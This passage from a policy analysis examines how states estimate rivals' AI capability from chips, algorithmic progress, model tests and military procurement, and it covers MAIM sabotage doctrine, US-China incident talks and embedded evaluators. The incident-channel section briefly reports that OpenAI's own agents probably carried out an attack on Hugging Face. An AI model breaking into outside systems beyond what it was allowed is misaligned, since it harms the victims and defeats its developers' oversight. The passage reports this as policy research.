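Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, compares older and newer model designs at several scales. The transformer, today's standard design, beat an older one called the LSTM by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 calculations and by 26 in runs of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. Rebalancing model size against the amount of training text added a factor of 3.7. All the innovations that work equally well at any scale added a combined factor of only 2.6 over about a decade.

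If this is right, hardware is a better guide to capability than the yearly rates suggest. Google published the transformer in 2017, so every developer knows about it, and those with the most chips gain the most from it. But Epoch AI points out that the researchers ran no experiment larger than about 10^18 calculations and had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their training text carefully and use models to write more of it. In an early example of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The more of the gain that comes from data, the worse hardware is as a guide to capability. A developer can buy or generate better data without adding any buildings, and a foreign observer would see little of it beyond the revenue of companies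 that sell data.

### How the error grows

An observer who tests a rival's new model measures the combined effect of the rival's compute and methods, without having to estimate each separately. After the test, uncertainty grows as the rival improves its methods in private. The table shows how much effective compute the rival could gain with the same chips, and how large a cluster it would need a year later to repeat a run that first took 100,000 H100e. The power figures use Colossus 2's ratio of 0.85 kilowatts per H100e.

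| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months | Chips for the same result a year later | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7× | 3× | 33,000 H100e | 28 MW |
| 10× | 3.2× | 10× | 10,000 H100e | 8.5 MW |
| 60× | 7.7× | 60× | 1,700 H100e | 1.4 MW |

At the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, six months of unseen gains add as much uncertainty about capability as the 1.7-fold error in estimating the size of a training run from its hardware. At the highest rate, the cluster needed to reach a given capability shrinks within a year from one that satellites could hardly miss to one that could pass for a supermarket. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute to catch runs that reach a given capability.

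An observer can correct for a rate of progress it knows, so uncertainty about the rate harms its estimate more than the average rate does. If the observer accepts Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, then after a year its estimate of effective compute is uncertain by a factor of 5 from efficiency alone. Adding the hardware error, a factor of 1.7, raises this to 5.4, assuming the two are independent. A perfect count of the rival's chips would therefore reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 5.4 to 5. With the narrower range of 2 to 6 times a year, efficiency and hardware contribute about equally, and a perfect count would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2.2 to 1.7.

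These rates are also industry averages, and developers differ at any one time. The Epoch AI newsletter's author acknowledges that one of his papers assumed all laboratories had equally good methods. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. An observer comparing two countries needs to know how their methods differ, and a worldwide average doesn't show that.

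Chip counts would be hardest to use as a guide to capability if AI systems did most AI research. Tadepalli models whether progress could then keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and the compute needed per task must fall fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of such an event. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

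If progress did accelerate this way, an observer watching only buildings would get no warning. Chips would still matter, because in Tadepalli's model the number of automated researchers is proportional to the compute available to run them. A country with nine times as many chips as its rival, and equally good methods, could run nine times as many automated researchers.

### A better model from a smaller run

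Observers who rank models by the size of their training runs can also get the order wrong. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5 was clearly better, scoring 2.65 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap equals about a year of progress at the frontier.

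Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages. They then learned to train reasoning models, and found that tripling the compute in the later stages helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had while competing with Anthropic and others.

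Two companies can also differ greatly in efficiency at the same time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth as much training compute. xAI presumably used more compute than it needed, since a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year. An observer who judged the two companies by compute would have put xAI far ahead.

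OpenAI's total compute gave a better indication. Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5. There is no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can check this prediction.

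### What else the chips are doing

Developers divide their chips among training runs, experiments and answering users' questions. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If GPT-4.5's final training run cost between $200 million and $500 million, a range that covers Epoch AI's rough figures, it used 4 to 10 percent of that year's research and development compute. An observer who assumed that the run used all of that compute would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 10 to 25.

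Developers use experiments to find the next gain in efficiency, so a company with many chips and a modest final training run may be about to improve quickly. Anthropic's prospectus does not separate training from research, but in September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five top developers use for research, training and answering users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

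A country's total compute is an even weaker guide to the size of any single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, though the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, a country's total will become a better guide to its strongest developers. In China, dozens of developers share the supply. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Huawei chips planned for 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 calculations a year, 20 times the estimate for training Grok 4. They doubt that this would be enough to create a leading model, because the chips are spread across so many companies and many are used to serve customers.

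### DeepSeek's R1 as a test

The best-known example of failing to anticipate a rival's progress is DeepSeek's R1, which Arnold uses in AI Frontiers to support the opacity thesis. He quotes a Cipher Brief article reporting that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. According to the article, this suggests that intelligence agencies had done only initial research on DeepSeek. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release.

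A good deal of evidence was already public:

| Date | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| 2021 | High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, builds a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes the learning algorithm it will use for R1 |
| May 2024 | It releases the weights of V2, whose low price sets off a price war among Chinese companies |
| August 2024 | Its engineers publish a paper describing the A100 cluster |
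| November 20, 2024 | It offers a preview of R1 and claims results on mathematics tests close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview |
| December 26, 2024 | It releases V3's weights with a report giving the number of chips, the training time and the cost of $5.6 million |
| January 20, 2025 | It releases R1 |

The cost figure that alarmed investors had been public for a month. Anyone could have downloaded V3 to check its ability, and people who had used the November preview knew that a reasoning model was coming. ChinaTalk had already published a long article in November 2024 that presented DeepSeek as a leader in China's AI race.

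An analyst who used chip supply to set an upper limit on China's AI capability would have concluded that R1 was well within reach. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a number equal to 0.2 percent of that year's deliveries.

No one could have told from chip counts or satellite images that R1 was coming. If each H800 and its share of the server and network drew about 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster that trained V3 needed only about 3 megawatts. Turning V3 into R1 took far less computing. DeepSeek later reported that this step cost $294,000, about 5 percent of the cost of V3's run.

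Whether V3's efficiency should have surprised analysts depends on how much computation Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a roughly comparable model. Anthropic has never published the figure, but Epoch AI estimates 1 to 4 × 10^25 calculations. By that estimate, DeepSeek used 3 to 12 times less for V3. Dario Amodei wrote at the time that V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. A threefold saving over ten months is a gain of about 4 times a year, close to the established trend, while a 12-fold saving over seven months is a gain of about 70 times a year, far above it. Amodei argued that the saving was ordinary, though he runs a competitor and was making a case for tighter export controls.

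People were therefore surprised mostly because they had not read the evidence. Two things weaken this conclusion. American intelligence assessments are secret, so agencies may have warned officials who paid no attention. DeepSeek's papers are also easier to pick out now than they were in 2024, when so many Chinese companies were announcing strong models that state media called it the "Hundred Model War." An analyst who had all their papers would have had trouble knowing which to test first. The release of V3 should have settled that question, but it came the day after Christmas, less than four weeks before a change of administration in Washington.

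Outsiders lacked a reliable count of DeepSeek's chips, and their estimates ranged from the 10,000 it had described to about 50,000. This uncertainty hardly mattered for R1, which needed so few chips, but it would have mattered for predicting how fast DeepSeek could improve or how many users it could serve.

### Upper and lower bounds

Hardware limits the size of the run a rival could carry out. The table applies the formula from the start of this section to the largest sites and to outside estimates of the chips in China, assuming 90 days at 40 percent of capacity.

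| Chips | H100e | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| All chips in China | 1,800,000 | 5.6 × 10^27 |

China's chips together would allow a training run 11 times the size of Grok 4's, but only if the government took every chip from every company and connected them all. The largest known Chinese sites could not quite match Grok 4's run in 90 days. Those sites are the more realistic limit, as long as China has no large concealed cluster and cannot split a frontier run between distant sites.

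These limits are far above what Chinese developers are known to have done. Epoch AI's estimate for the first stage of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training, 9.7 × 10^24, is a fortieth of what the Ulanqab site could do and less than a five-hundredth of the national figure. An observer who treated the limits as estimates would greatly overestimate the size of China's runs.

The limit still indicates what a rival cannot do soon. If one side can train with 3.5 × 10^27 calculations and the other with 3.8 × 10^26, the weaker side needs methods nine times as efficient to produce an equal model. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the weaker side would have to be two years ahead. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, it would have to be almost one year ahead. It would also have to keep those methods from leaking to the rival with more chips. Building more sites takes years, and the construction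 would usually be visible in satellite images.

Hardware also limits how much a rival can use a model. Producing a token takes about two calculations per active weight, a third of what training needs per token. For a model with 40 billion active weights, that is 80 billion calculations. If developers use 10 percent of their chips' capacity, a plausible figure because memory is usually the bottleneck, 100,000 H100e can produce about 11 trillion tokens a day. A model with ten times as many active weights would produce a tenth as many. This limit applies equally to a model that a state trained in secret, copied or stole. The limit rises as developers find more efficient ways to run models, but a tester with open weights can measure that efficiency directly.

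Testing a rival's models sets a lower bound on its capability without any estimate of its compute or efficiency. Chinese developers have demonstrably reached the level of American models released some four to eight months earlier, whatever their chip count implies. Each new release can raise that minimum at once. Hardware is most useful for judging what might lie above it. If a Chinese developer's model tested at the frontier tomorrow, for example, an observer could estimate from the country's chips how many copies of the model the developer could run and how large a training run it could attempt next.

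## What partial visibility does to a rivalry

A state that has tested its rival's models and counted its chips knows roughly the least the rival can do and the largest training run it could attempt. Before deciding how to respond, it also wants to know how fast the rival is improving and what the rival means to do with its AI. The kinds of evidence differ in how well they answer these questions, and none of them shows intention directly:

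| Evidence | Present capability | Pace | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | A reliable minimum | Good, but late by the length of the release gap | None |
| Companies' own scores | Rough, often too high | Rough, until a test saturates | Only the wish to sell |
| Chips and data centers | A loose upper limit | A year or more of warning before a very large site is ready | Scale, but not purpose |
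| Papers, staff moves and leaks | Methods more than results | Early signs of a new method | Occasional, from insiders |
| Military procurement notices | Little | Which projects are starting | What the armed forces want to buy |

A state's intentions are hard to infer because states with very different plans can take the same visible steps. In the collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to make better use of it. China would buy chips, hire researchers and copy American models whether it had that plan or meant to reach AGI first. Leaders can also change their plans much faster than anyone can build a data center.

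### How seeing more can calm a rivalry

Kreps thinks the dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when each side knows something important is coming but cannot tell how close the other is. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She concludes that fast progress in plain view may be safer than slow progress in secret. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because companies that race each other cut corners on safety. But he also wants governments to verify safety standards worldwide, so the two disagree more about pace than about visibility.

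Better visibility should slow a race between rivals. Suppose two states each have 100 units of computing power, and each builds enough to match the most its rival might have. If they can estimate each other's total only to within a factor of 1.7, the first state expands to 170 units, the second to 289, and the first again to 491. If they can estimate to within a factor of 1.2, the first state ends at 173 after the same three steps. Real governments run short of money and chips, and few plan purely for the worst case, but smaller errors should still slow the race.

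Visibility can also give a state time to respond to a rival's advance. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has this time. But they warn that an advance made inside a small data center may be essentially impossible to see from outside.

### How it can make a rivalry worse

Much of what rivals see is advertising. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he points out that the American government is heard less than companies that need to attract investors. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, they put the budget at $500 billion, enough for about 16 sites like Abilene by Epoch AI's estimate of that site's cost. Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI, said publicly that the partners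 didn't have the money. A Chinese planner had no good way to tell who was right, and preparing for the full $500 billion was the safer choice.

Accurate information can provoke a rival too. In October 1961, a month after the new intelligence estimate had disproved the missile gap, the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead in nuclear strength. The speech reassured Americans but showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. Many historians think Soviet inferiority in missiles was one of his reasons for sending some to Cuba the next year. Both governments knew by then which of them was ahead, although Kreps attributes the Cuban crisis to uncertainty.

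Pruet and colleagues warn that better awareness of a rival can also encourage adventurism by making a state confident that it would win. In Fearon's account of war, two states that agree on their relative strength have room to settle, so this danger should be greatest when only one of them can see the other clearly.

Plans for a single national project would be especially alarming to a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) criticize a congressional commission's proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They imagine a desert compound that Chinese satellites could easily observe, and expect that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

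### What transparency gives an attacker

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mainly blame the difficulty of monitoring. An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to be sure the other is complying, but not so much that either becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions. They trace this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Monitoring can make a state easier to attack because data collected to check one weapon can reveal the state's other capabilities or the location of its targets, according to a Belfer Center seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

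Information that helps a rival monitor AI data centers can also help it attack them. Analysts count cooling units to estimate a site's power, and Hendrycks and colleagues name cooling systems and nearby power plants as possible targets for sabotage. A list of every large AI site, with its power supply and tenants, would be as useful to a saboteur as to a treaty partner. A national total of chips would reassure a rival without showing it where to attack, but the rival could verify the total only by inspecting the sites.

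An inspector at a nuclear power reactor learns little about a country's conventional forces, but an inspector checking an AI model's purpose might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think traditional arms control will fail for AI.

They propose instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable. Members would, for example, put cryptographic watermarks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. This would give observers some of the information they now lack about a system's purpose. But a state that wanted to hide a system would not mark it, so the cartel would still need audits that could find unmarked systems, and those audits would face the same trade-off.

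In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries to accept arms control, with more intrusive verification in some cases than in others, according to New Books Network's summary of the book.

### Sabotage on uncertain evidence

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act on what they see of rivals' AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would begin with espionage. They could then secretly tamper with training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling, and fire missiles at data centers. As a last resort, they could threaten targets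 unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the AI powers, because spying on a project and disrupting it are both fairly easy.

To use this threat sensibly, a state must judge whether a rival's project is close to superintelligence and whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service. It can be wrong in two ways:

| | The rival is close | The rival is not close |
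|---|---|---|
| The state attacks | It delays a real threat but risks retaliation | False alarm: it attacks without cause, perhaps hitting a civilian cloud service, and risks retaliation |
| The state waits | Missed warning: the rival may gain lasting dominance, or lose control of its AI | The rivalry continues without an attack |

Let p be the chance that the threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the loss that a timely attack would prevent, after subtracting the cost of the attack. Attacking then looks better than waiting when:

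p > F / (F + M)

If F and M are equal, the state should attack only when it thinks the threat is more likely real than not. If M is ten times F, a chance of about 9 percent is enough, and if M is a hundred times F, about 1 percent. Much of the disagreement about MAIM therefore depends on how the two losses compare. A government that believes a rival's superintelligence would end its independence will consider M enormous, but a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also be catastrophic, so F may be enormous too.

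Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making such a bid. Intelligence agencies would notice 80 percent of real bids, and they would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. When an alarm comes, the chance that it is real is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent

Seven alarms in ten would be false, yet a state that put M at ten times F would attack after every alarm. Catching every real bid would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 34 percent. To make an alarm 90 percent reliable, the agencies would have to cut false alarms from 10 percent of quiet years to about 0.5 percent. Public evidence is nowhere near good enough for that. Satellites cannot distinguish training from serving customers, and a year without new tests can leave an estimate of effective compute uncertain by a factor of five. Outsiders do not know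 how much better secret intelligence is.

In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes how fear of an attack could make one more likely. A state that thinks its rival is about to sabotage it has a reason to strike first, and the rival can reason the same way. Mueller is less worried about a major war, because leaders rarely start one when they know the risks are large. He thinks small or deniable attacks are harder to deter, and these include most of the steps in MAIM that come before missile strikes.

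The harm from a missed warning also depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues compare capability that rises gradually as developers add resources with capability that jumps. In the gradual case, the country that is behind loses little by waiting and has no strong reason to attack. In the abrupt case, it may prefer the damage from a war now to a worse position later. MAIM therefore depends most on observation in the abrupt case, where a sudden gain gives the least warning.

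Secrecy creates a further problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help a saboteur avoid detection. But a developer that blames its own software for a sabotaged run doesn't learn that its rival will punish a bid for dominance. A nervous government could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make clear in advance that it is ready to retaliate and what steps it would take, in order. They also suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Such inspections would greatly reduce false alarms, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI inspectors are speculative.

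### Military use

Commercial evidence is a poor guide to what a rival's armed forces do with AI. A model's benchmark score does not show whether an army has connected the model to its drones. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial progress to remain fairly visible, but warn that a state could use its civilian industry as cover for military work.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army, publishes many of its requests for bids and its contract awards. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have collected thousands of them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, surveillance and targeting, among other tasks. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the researchers' wider findings, which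 include projects on drone swarms, deepfakes, ship tracking and unmanned combat vehicles.

Contract awards also show who does the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The notices list 1,560 winners, only 338 of which won more than once. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA still make up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. If each notice has one winner, the 338 repeat winners received about 57 percent of the awards. A foreign intelligence service could concentrate on the repeat winners, but it would then miss newcomers.

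Some notices connect the military to models that outsiders have tested. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a military unit can use the models without the company's help, so the tenders are weak evidence that the company is cooperating. The published weights also let the PLA use the same DeepSeek models that CAISI has tested, but outsiders can't see what the PLA gains by training them further on its own data.

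A procurement request shows what a buyer wants, and an award shows that it has chosen a supplier, but neither shows that the system works. In February 2026 the PLA banned a company, Shanxi 100 Trust, from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as common. The most secret projects presumably never appear on public websites, so procurement notices could overrepresent ordinary projects and omit the most important ones. CSET still recommends following the notices over time, because a change in what the PLA asks for can be an early sign that it is putting a system into service.

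The notices are the best public evidence of intention, but they are still ambiguous because a better targeting system is as useful to a defender as to an invader. Chinese analysts face the same problem when they read American contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which showed that it wanted their models but not much about how it would use them in a war.

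### Replacing guesses with disclosure

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI." Neither quoted passage defines "incident." On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries also expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. The channel was still being set up. Bessent planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet around a summit on November 18 and 19, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

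The channel could be most useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to find that its own agents were probably behind it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have had nine days to wonder whether the American government was responsible. A prompt message might have prevented retaliation, though Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe it. A message is easy to fake, so technical evidence that the victim could check would make it more convincing.

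An exchange of testing methods would help each government interpret the other's results, for example by showing which harness a tester used, without requiring either to reveal its best model.

The other new source of disclosure is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the research group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed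 the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Evaluators inside a company can see its unreleased models, which foreign observers cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, as one of OpenAI's evaluators, but the timing supports it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators publicly confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. If they confirmed a claim that no internal model exceeds a certain level of ability, a rival would have an approximate upper limit on the developer's models, which it cannot get from tests of released models.

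The present arrangements are not designed for that. Anthropic keeps information about compute and training, which a foreign analyst would most want, out of public reports because it is commercially sensitive. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies also control what evaluators see. Anthropic pays Accenture, with which it already has a joint business. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

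These commitments also come from American companies, so for now they would mostly help China see the United States. Kreps warns that a state that opens up when the other doesn't may put itself at a disadvantage. Beijing might also doubt American evaluators who work under contract to the companies they assess. Chinese officials would have more reason to trust the findings if they could send their own experts, but American companies would then be admitting the people they most want to keep away from their methods.
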